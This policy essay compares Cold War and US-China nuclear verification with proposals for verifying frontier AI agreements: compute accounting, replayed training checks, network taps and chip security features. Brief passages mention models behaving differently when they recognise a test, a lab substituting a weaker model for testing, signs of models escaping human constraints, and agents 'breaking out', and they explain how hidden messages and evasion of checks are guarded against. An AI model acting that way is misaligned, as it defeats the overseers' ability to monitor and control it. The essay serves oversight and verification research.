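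The theory is still useful for sorting proposals about AI. Chinese and American officials could exchange written advice on how to organise a red team. Monitoring hardware that both governments trusted would be more like the locks of the 1990s, because engineers from both countries would have to design, inspect and try to break it together.

### The Chinese weapons laboratories

China's weapons scientists had spent years trying to build the kind of relationship Ding describes. Their go-between was Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai, who first visited Los Alamos in 1978 with a scientific delegation. Few people, even in China, knew of his ties to the weapons programme. Yang arranged Agnew's trip to Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site in the northwestern desert, where Hecker says no Westerner had been before. Agnew walked through the tunnels and took home pieces of rock for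 Los Alamos to analyse. American seismologists needed the samples for the same reason they had wanted to know about the rock in Kazakhstan. The Chinese had let a private visitor who simply asked take home information that could help the United States estimate the size of their tests.

The relationship survived the Tiananmen Square killings better than trade did. A visit to Lop Nur planned for 1989 fell through, but five Americans went in June 1990, while CoCom's members were holding off on further easing of export controls on China. Three of the five worked in intelligence analysis, and their hosts knew it. When Chinese weapons officials visited the American laboratories in February 1994, they asked to see the Nevada test site in return, but the Energy Department refused.

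Hecker went to China twice that year. The Soviet collapse had left nuclear material badly guarded, and he feared that China might have the same problem. He found little sign of turmoil, but guards and safety practices at the civilian institute he toured in Beijing were lax or missing. His laboratory also concluded that Chinese warheads were probably not safe by design: if the ordinary explosive in one went off by accident at a single point, it might cause a nuclear explosion. China relied on careful handling to prevent this.

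Both trips showed how much friendly hosts can leave out. In October 1994 Hu Side, the director of the Chinese weapons laboratory, entertained the Americans at its main site in Mianyang, Sichuan. That week China tested a new type of warhead at Lop Nur, which Hecker did not know at the time.

The Chinese scientists wanted to work on lasers, shock waves, computing and, above all, basic science, and said they were interested in weapon safety. The State Department approved a programme in July 1994 but limited it to non-proliferation and the safeguarding of nuclear material. Officials from six agencies supervised every contact. The two sides started joint projects in 1997, and in June 1998 they spent a week at the civilian institute in Beijing demonstrating how to protect and account for nuclear material. Their agenda included technology for verifying agreements, but neither side used any of it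 to check the other.

### The espionage charges

The programme ended because of the Cox report. Christopher Cox's committee in the House of Representatives first investigated the satellite launches, and in October 1998 widened its inquiry to espionage at the nuclear laboratories. In 1995 a Chinese informant had walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with documents showing that China had detailed information on the W-88, a modern American submarine warhead.

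The committee's report concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American warheads. It also alleged that China was using the laboratory exchanges as an intelligence tool (Brandt and Hecker, 2023, *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China*). In March 1999 *The New York Times* reported a theft at Los Alamos, and two days later the laboratory fired one of its scientists, Wen Ho Lee. He was held in solitary confinement, but prosecutors never charged him with spying. He pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge apologised to him. The newspaper later said that its coverage had fallen short of its standards.

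The accusation was partly true. A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah found in April 1999 that China had obtained classified American weapons information by espionage, and that this had probably sped up its work. But the panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones, and had not yet seen any effect on China's deployed weapons. It suggested a separate assessment of scientific contacts with China, noting their possible value for safety. Congress ignored that advice. Hecker says nobody has proved that spies took the secrets from Los Alamos. He is not neutral, since he ran the laboratory during the years in question, but the informant's documents did not settle where the leak was.

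Hecker also argues that the Chinese came less for particular secrets than to learn how American laboratories recruited people, ran experiments and tested computer codes, and that they later rebuilt their weapons laboratory along those lines. He means this to rebut the charge of theft, but a hawk could reasonably find it more alarming than theft. New Paradigms Forum's *Competitive Strategy vis-a-vis China* similarly says that China's civilian nuclear industry grew in considerable part by systematically acquiring foreign technology. But most of what Hecker describes came through universities, published work and scientists returning home, and a narrow programme on guarding nuclear material did little to add to it.

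It was China that cut off the laboratory exchanges. The charges had humiliated its weapons scientists at home, where the public, and even friends and relatives, believed the scientists had stolen their achievements. In 2004 Hu Side told Hecker that the Chinese side would resume work if the Energy Department stated in writing that past cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, who ran the American weapons complex, favoured resuming it. He could get the Bush administration to agree to "legal", but not to "beneficial". The Obama administration also refused to sign, although Obama had spoken in favour of the exchanges as a candidate.

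The weapons laboratory had also been working with Russia's weapons institutes since the early 1990s, and its president described the cooperation as continuing in a 2020 letter to them. From what Hecker could find in Russian publications, the two sides worked mainly on science relevant to weapons, and less on the safety and security topics that the Americans had insisted on.

### What carried on

American laboratories could still work with China's civilian nuclear institutes. In 2005 they helped stage another demonstration of how to guard nuclear material, and before the 2008 Olympics they helped improve security at 11 facilities holding radioactive sources. But they did not regain access to the weapons complex, where a theft or accident would have been most dangerous.

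Workshops run by a university avoided part of the problem. Hecker moved to Stanford in 2005, and from 2014 Stanford held six workshops in Beijing with Chinese experts, including staff from the weapons laboratory's policy centre. Brandt and Hecker explain that the workshops avoided the fear of leaks by dealing with what security systems had to guard against, since Chinese engineers could already build whatever systems they needed. In one exercise, young specialists from both countries planned a "dirty bomb" attack on an imaginary city, and in the next they chose radiation detectors to stop it. In 2018 the group discussed how to verify that North Korea had given up its weapons. As with the nuclear suppliers in the 1970s, it was easier to talk about checking a third country.

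The last workshop took place in October 2019, and the pandemic then stopped the programme. Brandt and Hecker concede that its success is hard to measure, but point to good attendance and to Chinese colleagues' efforts to keep it going when official policy seemed to obstruct it. A 2020 review by Brad Roberts of Lawrence Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, found that semi-official nuclear dialogues with China had improved each side's understanding of the other's terms and fears, but had no lasting effect on policy and did little to reduce mistrust.

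The most tangible remnant of American nuclear work with China is a nuclear security training centre. China promised at a 2010 summit on nuclear security to open it, and in January 2011 Presidents Obama and Hu agreed to build it together. It opened in March 2016 in a science park 35 kilometres from Tiananmen Square, and trains people from across the Asia-Pacific to test security equipment, detect intruders and stop smugglers. Simon Thorpe, a fellow at NTI, doubts that the two governments could easily agree on such a project today.

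Official contact on nuclear security has since broken down, according to NTI, which has helped to organise unofficial talks since 2018. Chinese and American experts met at the centre on July 28 and 29, 2026, to discuss AI in nuclear security, new types of reactor and attacks on nuclear plants. Thorpe reports that they agreed that people should stay involved in every decision that AI supports inside a nuclear facility, and that armies should never strike one. The experts can recommend this to their governments but can't commit them to it.

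### Why the Soviet channel did better

No embargo ended any of this work. American and Soviet teams measured each other's bombs while CoCom restricted exports to the Soviet Union, and Chinese weapons scientists received American visitors when CoCom's members had just stopped relaxing controls on China. That is encouraging for Sheehan, Singer and others who would keep the chip controls and still talk with China. The Chinese work ended in a spy scandal, but the same fear of losing technology drives both embargoes and spy scandals. The Cox committee began with satellite launches, a trade in which the laboratories had no part, before its inquiry reached them. A big chip-smuggling case could likewise end an AI safety channel, however careful its members had been.

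Hecker stresses parity as the main difference between the two cases. By the time of the test-ban treaty of 1996, the United States had carried out 1,054 nuclear tests, the Soviet Union 715 and China about 45. American scientists worked with the Russians as equals, and in 1988 neither superpower would have let the other visit its test site without a visit in return. China had more to learn, so the Americans worried more about giving away information, and could turn down a request to see the Nevada test site without losing much.

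Parity may matter to Beijing as well. China has about 600 warheads against more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia, and refuses to join arms talks with them. "One should not ask the restrained to do more," it has said. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* argues that China now seems to be racing for nuclear parity instead of negotiating from behind, and that this is the closer parallel to AI. That argument conflicts with McGuire's expectation that China will accept limits once it falls further behind. Still, the weaker side was remarkably open in the 1980s and 1990s, when it hoped to learn something. China received visitors while it was behind, but being behind has kept it from accepting binding limits.

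Leaders' support also differed. Gorbachev wanted a test ban and Reagan wanted an on-site method of checking yields, so both had reasons to complete the 1988 experiment. The Chinese programme depended on middle-ranking officials, and its strongest supporter in the Energy Department, Charles Curtis, left in 1997. Two later administrations said they favoured resuming it, but neither would accept the minor political damage of including one adjective in a letter.

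Keeping the scope narrow protected secrets in both cases, but it did not always hold the other side's interest. Moscow cared about the yield of American tests as much as Washington cared about the yield of Soviet ones. With China, Washington chose to work on guarding nuclear material, but Hu Side told Hecker that only about 100 of the weapons laboratory's 20,000 employees worked on that. The rest had no stake in continuing the exchange. If American officials limit AI talks to the topics they consider safe to share, they may end up talking mostly to Chinese specialists with little influence over the companies that train the models.

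Cooperation can end even between peers. Russia stopped most of its joint work with the United States on guarding nuclear material at the end of 2014, months after it annexed Crimea. Politics in Washington have not become any easier for China. A recent congressional report on Energy Department research, *Containment Breach*, accuses the department of letting China exploit American science, and Hecker compares it with the Cox report for that reason.

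### A quantity to measure

The scientists in 1988 had an advantage that nobody checking AI would have. An underground explosion has a yield, which instruments can measure and both countries understood in the same way. The test happened at a known place and date. Its seismic waves crossed the border regardless of the host's wishes, so each government could roughly check the other from home and needed permission only for more accurate checks. The host could not make a bomb look smaller by spreading it over many sites, because that would mean setting off several smaller bombs.

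The limit also did not go out of date, because a 150-kiloton explosion was as powerful in 1990 as in 1974. The nearest equivalent in AI is a cap on the number of operations in a training run, but a data centre does not emit a signal that reveals this number, and each year developers can train a more capable model with the same number of operations. Other promises that governments might want to check, such as keeping a model from helping terrorists, have no natural unit of measurement.

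Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) start from this difficulty in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*. The twelve American, European and Chinese contributors, including Ding, draw on past cooperation and examine how governments could turn their goals for AI into concrete claims that someone can check. The negotiators of the Joint Verification Experiment could skip that step because Nixon and Brezhnev had agreed on a 150-kiloton limit in 1974.

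## Whether frontier AI can be verified with China without giving technology away

Once two governments agree on a claim about AI to check, each needs evidence that will satisfy a suspicious rival without letting that rival copy its models. In a paper published on November 24, 2026, Shih and colleagues describe three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. They say that some of the mechanisms are more mature than others, and that authorities and companies in both countries would have to help find arrangements both sides could accept.

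Going by the names, oversight relies on people such as inspectors, proof relies on computations that someone else can check, and infrastructure relies on equipment installed around the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, lists what these methods must establish together. They must show that a developer did the work it declared, that this work followed the rules, that the declared data centres did nothing else, and that there are no undeclared ones. A cheat will exploit the weakest check, so the system is only about as good as that check.

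To compare the methods, suppose the United States and China banned training runs above 10^26 operations. A company with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second (roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100) and running at 40% of capacity, could reach that limit in about 29 days (10^26 / (10^5 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds).

### Inspectors and insiders

Oversight would start with declared data centres, inspectors who count the chips, and cameras. The next step would be what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. The operator would record what its chips did and have to show that the chip hours it can't account for are too few for a forbidden run.

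In the example, the banned run takes about 69 million chip-hours. The 100,000 chips supply 876 million chip-hours in a year, so the company could hide the run in about 8% of its capacity. To rule this out, it would have to account convincingly for more than 92% of the year's chip-hours. Inspectors with cameras can locate and count the chips, but they can't determine what the chips compute.

Inspections give away little technology. Baker and colleagues point out that a list of data centres is far less useful to a competitor than a model or its code, and that Washington and Moscow told each other where their nuclear bases were. Neither side would have to trust the other's chips. Inspectors also need only permission, since the technology they would use already exists.

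Export controls on chips create a legal problem for verification. A Chinese company that declared smuggled chips would be giving evidence to American prosecutors, and a company that left them out would be breaching the new agreement from the start. Washington would probably have to promise not to use the declarations to enforce export controls, which the controls' supporters in Congress would strongly oppose.

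Insiders can report violations that inspectors miss. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews simple, well precedented and nearly ready to use, though their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A Chinese engineer who reported a secret project to foreigners would take an enormous personal risk. Baker and colleagues outline ways to protect whistleblowers from their own governments, but few engineers in Beijing seem likely to rely on them.

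### Repeating the work

A verifier can check what the chips did by repeating some of the calculations. While a model is training, the developer regularly saves a copy of it, along with the data and code used to get from one copy to the next. The developer runs each file through a hash function, which produces a short string, called a hash, that changes if anyone alters the file. The developer immediately gives the hashes to the other government but keeps the files.

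Months later, the other government picks a few intervals at random. The developer sends the files for those intervals to a sealed data centre that both sides trust. Machines there confirm that the files match the old hashes. They then repeat the training from one saved copy and compare the result with the next copy. If the two agree, that stretch of training happened as declared. The only information that has to leave the data centre is whether the check passed or failed.

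A verifier can detect false records with relatively few checks. According to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), if a fraction *p* of the records is false, *k* random checks will find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With 3,200 checks, a verifier has a 96% chance of catching a developer who falsified one record in a thousand, however many records there are. A company that disguised the banned run as ordinary work would have to falsify about 8% of a year's records, and 36 checks would catch it about 95% of the time. If the company reported the chips as idle instead, power meters could show that they were busy.

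The same method addresses the worry that a laboratory might submit a weaker model for safety testing under the name of its best one. If the tested model's hash matches that of the model customers use, they are the same model.

Repeating an AI computation rarely gives exactly the same numbers, so the checker has to allow some tolerance, which a cheat can try to exploit. Baker and colleagues also list as unsolved the problem of spotting data and code designed to pass the repeat test. Scher and Thiergart call the sealed data centre "a tall order" as well.

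Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, are more hopeful. They think governments could verify compliance with rules for data centres within a few years if they built one mutually trusted centre and installed special-purpose checking hardware in the others. They discuss putting the trusted centre in a neutral place.

Denying China chips makes such a centre harder to build, because the centre would need chips that can reproduce Chinese laboratories' work. If those laboratories trained on Huawei chips, Beijing would have to supply some for foreigners to examine. If they trained on Nvidia chips and the centre were in China, American officials would have to license its equipment.

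Cryptography may eventually make the sealed building unnecessary. In an example from Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, the United States or China would run an agreed program on its private data, and the other country could confirm that the program and data were the right ones while seeing only the result. This technique is called a zero-knowledge proof. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* keeps it as a backup plan until it matures. The main plan is to repeat the work on machines with no connection to the outside world.

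### Taps on the wires

Equipment around a data centre can record what goes in and out. Cankaya and colleagues propose a gateway device on every cable that links a data centre's chips to the outside world. It would work as follows:

1. Data passes through the device, which rewrites the parts of each packet where someone could hide a message, such as spare fields in the address information, and evens out the timing, since a sender can also signal by varying the gaps between packets.
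2. The device computes a hash of the contents and sends only the hash to the foreign verifier.
3. A passive splitter in the optical fibre gives the data centre's owner a copy of everything the verifier receives, so the owner can see that nothing but hashes is leaving.
4. The owner keeps the original data. The verifier later picks hashes at random, and the owner has to produce the matching data in a secure facility, where machines repeat the work.

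Rewriting the packets requires random numbers. Whoever chose them could use them to smuggle out information, so the two sides would generate them together through a digital coin toss. The device doesn't need a processor that both governments trust, because each side can watch the parts it doesn't trust.

The device is meant to make it infeasible to get a forbidden model, or much of its output, out through the cables without leaving a record, but it would not stop a government from training one. Cankaya and colleagues leave it to others to guard against hidden radio links and engineers carrying data out on storage drives. They also have no full solution for messages hidden in customers' prompts, because customers can type whatever they like.

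Taps suit a divided chip market better than the other technical methods because they can work with any brand of chip and engineers can add them to existing data centres. Chinese laboratories could therefore keep buying from Huawei. The secure facility would still need matching chips to repeat the work, and the taps might need an American export licence, as the recording equipment for Kazakhstan did in 1986.

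Cankaya and colleagues have designed the device but not built it. They estimate that a demonstration version would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Other groups have started on hardware. Amodo reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot that combines network taps with repeated computation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The startup Lucid Computing is letting a government-funded red team attack its equipment on racks of H100 servers. The red team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures. Amodo makes these tools and wants governments to pay for more of them, but the testbed provides the right kind of evidence. A rack holds dozens of chips, so these tests are far smaller than the example, in which the cheat has 100,000.

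Harack and colleagues judged in July 2025 that governments could not yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. The same month, Baker and colleagues expected that a determined state could get around the technical methods until researchers had made much more progress. Neither group called verification ready, and this is significant because both include people who work on it professionally.

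### Whose chips to trust

The most convenient method would use security features that some AI chips already have. Secure boot prevents a chip from running unapproved system software. Confidential Computing lets several parties send encrypted data to an agreed program on a particular chip. The chip runs the program without revealing the data to anyone and signs the result. An American tester could run secret questions on a secret Chinese model without either side seeing the other's material. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried this kind of testing with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy tools.

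Both sides would have to trust any chip used for verification. Baker and colleagues think a chip's built-in features could offer the clearest view of what it is doing, but they call untrusted suppliers a severe problem and expect that skilled attackers could break current versions. A chip's location could also be estimated from how long it takes to answer signals from servers around the world. But Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake the answers from somewhere else.

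China already distrusts American chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator pointed to calls in the US Congress for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its products had backdoors. Beijing had an interest in helping Huawei, but its suspicion was plausible. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing AI agreements, four of which include kill switches. To Beijing, a chip that reports its location to foreigners and that they can turn off looks like a weapon, whatever its stated purpose. Washington also requires American laboratory tests for H200 sales, which give Chinese buyers another reason to suspect tampering.

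Americans would have the same trouble with Chinese chips. According to Baker and colleagues, Huawei has built or announced a form of Confidential Computing. But a government that controls a chip's supplier might have the chip's circuits altered during manufacture, and a software update can't remove such a change. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey that found no single inspection technique good enough against a highly capable opponent.

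Export controls and Beijing's wish for independence are speeding Chinese laboratories' move to Chinese chips, so security features in American chips will cover less of China's AI work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds checks built into hardware feasible in principle but uneven in practice. It warns that they depend on a few companies making the world's advanced chips, which will not last indefinitely. An agreement that relied on Nvidia's security features might have worked in 2022, but one signed now would do better to rely on taps and inspectors.

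### What needs no permission

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) separates methods that need the suspected country's consent from those that need little or none. The second group includes satellites and spying. It also includes testing published models, which nuclear inspectors could never do. Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, so anyone can download the models and test them.

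Anthropic cites a finding that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of malicious requests, which came from such a test by the US government's AI testing centre. The testers did not need a treaty or a Chinese visa, and DeepSeek's engineers could run the same requests themselves to check the figure.

*Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026), by an associate professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, explains why such results may not persuade Chinese readers, though it is about American evaluation in general and does not reply to the DeepSeek test. Dong objects that American institutions write most of the standards, for products from American companies, and that access to Anthropic's Mythos model followed "geopolitical camps" more closely than safety records. Dong writes that, in Beijing's view, such a system "cannot be separated from the interests of those companies".

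The complaint about access is fair. American testers can download China's open models, but the leading American models are closed, so Chinese testers can examine only what the companies choose to offer. Dong still wants testing, but by third parties and in a form that others can repeat. Others can repeat the test of DeepSeek's models, but a rival government ran it, not a third party.

Tests of published models also reveal nothing about models that a company or an army keeps to itself, and little about how a developer trained the published ones, as Baker and colleagues note. A Chinese laboratory could publish a harmless model and keep a dangerous one secret. If Beijing became worried about foreign tests, it could tell companies to stop publishing weights.

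### A training run that shrinks every year

Everything so far assumes that a forbidden training run is large. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability about sixfold each year. The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute used a slower rate of threefold a year. The table applies both rates to the illustrative run of 10^26 operations. It assumes that the rates hold steady, which is not guaranteed, and that each chip, including its cooling, needs about a kilowatt.

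| Years later | Operations needed (sixfold gains) | Chips for a 29-day run | Power | Chips if gains are threefold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 100,000 | 100 MW | 100,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 17,000 | 17 MW | 33,000 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 2,800 | 2.8 MW | 11,000 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 460 | 0.5 MW | 3,700 |

Satellites are the first to stop detecting the run. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellite images reliably reveal data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 chips, because cooling them takes large water-cooled plant, which looks out of place on a fairly small building. The cooling units for 1,000 chips look like those on a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. In one test, a program searching satellite images found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones.

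At sixfold gains, the run would drop below 10,000 chips after about 15 months. A cheat could get below that number sooner by using fewer chips for longer, since after one year 5,000 chips could finish the run in about 97 days. The cheat could also spread the run over several sites. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the 10-megawatt figure comes from a single analysis of public information, and that intelligence agencies can probably do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten also think a government trying to hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips might succeed, so even the original run could escape notice.

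Chip counts would have to become much more precise. Koopmanschap and Barten cite research by Epoch AI, which tracks AI trends. Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, and attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming an owner. The 100,000 chips in the example are about 9% of that 1.12 million, and a careful count might notice them missing. After a year the cheater would need only 1.5% of the 1.12 million, and after two years 0.25%, and few customs services could find a gap that small.

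A fixed legal threshold would also allow more capable models each year. If the ceiling stayed at 10^26 operations, developers a year later could legally train a model that would have taken 6 × 10^26 when the treaty was signed. Negotiators would have to cut the limit to 1.7 × 10^25 to keep it equally strict. After three years of sixfold annual gains, even the draft treaty's much lower cap of 10^24 would allow models that take about 2 × 10^26 operations to train today.

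This may already have happened. On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that better algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in ability. The ban in the example would have allowed those models. Kaplan added that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had typically been too high. If outsiders misjudge an American company's compute, they are unlikely to estimate a Chinese company's more accurately.

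But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Companies need chips to find better algorithms and to run models for millions of users, so a government could still learn something about a rival's capacity by counting its chips, even if it could no longer rule out a single forbidden training run.

Koopmanschap and Barten suggest tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for them later. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced chips, and three firms make the fast memory they need, so there are few places to watch. If every new chip went straight to a monitored site, governments would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. China's own chip factories would need inspectors too, because export controls have given China a strong incentive to expand them.

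Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could restrict a given level of AI ability indefinitely. They see verification as a way to watch the frontier, so that governments can understand new abilities and build defences before those abilities spread. That aim is more modest than a permanent ban, and it is undermined less when reaching a given ability takes smaller training runs.

### Whether software leaves a trace

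The sceptics' best argument is about physics. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) work at an American national laboratory and want arms control for AI to succeed, so their doubts count for more than those of people who oppose it. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, they observe that nuclear verification rests on repeatable physical measurements, as the 1988 experiment did. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked like it from the outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads.

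Fujimoto and Benz say researchers have no accepted way of detecting that a system will behave dangerously before it does, and that methods for reading a model's inner workings are too immature to settle disputes between experts, let alone governments. They compare military AI with biological weapons, where governments have failed for decades to agree on inspections because research skills are widespread, laboratories are both public and private, and equipment has both peaceful and military uses.

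Harack and colleagues reply that software runs on chips, which are physical objects that governments can put controls on. They add that the cryptography that would check the chips' work already protects much of the world's internet traffic. This answers part of the objection. But when a customer's browser checks a bank's website, the bank wants to pass the check, while a government that is cheating would keep its forbidden work away from the checking equipment altogether. Cryptography can show that a record has not changed since it was made, but only inspectors or intelligence can show that all the chips are being recorded.

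An older reply depends less on cryptography. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) reviews three types of nuclear agreement and concludes that, with preparation, checking AI would pose no worse problems than nuclear inspectors have already managed. Governments would need affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets. They would also need an initial system, even one with gaps, and the legal powers to close those gaps quickly when leaders wanted to. AI is less like biology on this point, because a small laboratory can grow a pathogen with ordinary equipment, while training a frontier model still takes thousands of chips from very few suppliers. The table suggests how quickly that difference could shrink.

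The sceptics are right about verifying how models behave, though the engineers have the better case on verifying computing. Given access, two governments could probably learn to confirm that a declared data centre was used as its owner said and that a particular model passed a particular test before release, but they could not confirm that the model was safe. Dong, who thinks Beijing and Washington should build verification systems first and let trust follow, concedes that models may behave differently when they recognise a test, and wants the checks to be continuous and jointly designed.

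Joint design would expose some technology too, but it can start with things neither side needs to hide. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* weighs four risks of cooperating with a rival and finds research on verification particularly well suited to cooperation. Chinese and American engineers could take turns attacking the same network tap on a rack of obsolete chips. They would learn how to break a tap, which each government would want to know before relying on one, and they wouldn't need a frontier model to do it.

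## What terms would bring China into frontier AI testing

Chinese and American engineers cannot attack the same network tap until their governments agree to send them. In 2026 the two governments agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other about accidents. That is more than they had achieved in the previous two years, but they have not yet tested anything together.

### The talks of 2026

The only result of the Geneva talks of May 2024 was an agreement later that year between Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. The two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again until May 2026, when Trump visited Beijing and agreed with Xi to start an official dialogue. Treasury Secretary Bessent said the dialogue would aim to keep powerful models from non-state actors, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously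 optimistic*, an issue of the newsletter AI Safety in China from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI. He expected the dialogue to start within four to eight weeks, but it took 18 weeks.

Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng held the first round in New York on September 20. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that twelve days earlier, three American agencies had accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models, probably with Beijing's knowledge. China called the accusation groundless but still sent its delegation.

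The round of AI talks was part of the two countries' trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), which quotes China's commerce ministry. In 2024 the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Now the officials who negotiate tariffs also run the AI talks, although most advocates of a separate safety channel want to keep trade disputes out of it. One advantage of the arrangement is that Bessent and He have influence with their presidents, while the nuclear laboratory exchanges with China depended on middle-ranking officials who could not protect them.

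Trump said before the September summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to SCSP. He and Xi still agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House promised another exchange "by November 2026" in a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) also gave November.

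It is unclear whether that round took place. On November 10 Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On November 16 the Commerce Department tightened the chip controls, and three days later Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen. Press accounts of the summit describe no separate session of AI specialists. The promised exchange may have meant the leaders' own meeting, as The Korea Times guessed in September.

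On his return, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This extends the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons to other military action. Neither side has explained how the pledge will work, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, and it would be extremely hard to check from outside an army. No exchange on testing was reported.

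The incident channel is just as vague. As of mid-November, the two governments had not said publicly who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the channel would need named contacts, emergency procedures and a way to classify incidents. Earlier hotlines have failed in crises. In 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

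Companies are not part of the channel either, though they would usually learn of an accident first. If another swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out, the company would have to tell the US government, which would then have to decide whether to embarrass an American company by telling the Chinese government.

### Who would do the testing for China

Foreign institutes would probably turn first to the China AI Safety and Development Association, whose main job is to represent China abroad. It can bring important people together. Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* reports that in July 2025 the association hosted the first plenary session on safety at the conference in Shanghai, where the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned that people could misuse AI to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. But when Singer and colleagues studied the association that year, it was not set up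 to test models itself, and an association of research institutions presumably can't make a company hand one over.

Another Chinese body, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), does run tests. CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry, launched a safety benchmark in April 2024 and works with an industry alliance to get companies to take part. Its 2026 programme includes an assessment of how autonomously AI writes code, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter.

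CAICT's benchmark covers whether a model shows an "appeal for power" or an "inclination for anti-humanity", but its May 2025 update gave results only for hallucination, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact. All fifteen models hallucinated more than 10% of the time, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. A foreign institute would be much more interested in the results that CAICT did not publish.

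A workable Chinese delegation might therefore combine diplomats from the association with testers from CAICT or the Shanghai AI Lab. Concordia AI could add an outside view. It runs its own monitoring platform and reported in August that risk scores had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold (*AI Safety in China*).

### Signs of official concern

In September 2026 China's AI regulator drew attention to loss of control and to the use of AI in biology, Concordia AI reports. In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential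 risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

Chinese and foreign experts had already used similar wording, listing risks to "even human survival" in a report for the state-run World Internet Conference, according to a summary by AI Safety in China. But a party journal carries far more authority than a conference report, and officials who want stricter rules can now quote it.

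The essay says much less about what China would let foreigners do. Two months before it appeared, the foreign ministry dismissed American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering". The two positions are consistent if Beijing fears both powerful AI and restraint on American terms. A government with both fears would regulate its own companies, which China is doing, and keep foreign inspectors out.

China has also adopted AI export controls. In October, Concordia AI judged that they would not end the publication of model weights. A contributor to *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a forum run by Stanford's DigiChina, had wondered in July whether talk of such controls reflected worry about alignment or about losing know-how. If the worry is about losing know-how, a Chinese laboratory might one day need its government's permission to show an unpublished model to foreign testers, as American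 laboratories might.

### Whether chip denial is leverage

American policy on selling chips to China reversed more than once between 2025 and 2026. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. In July it allowed them again, and Nvidia later agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell the stronger H200 to China in exchange for 25% of the revenue, and the Commerce Department changed its licensing policy the next month. The administration asked for money and for conditions on supply and testing, but did not ask China for any commitment on AI safety.

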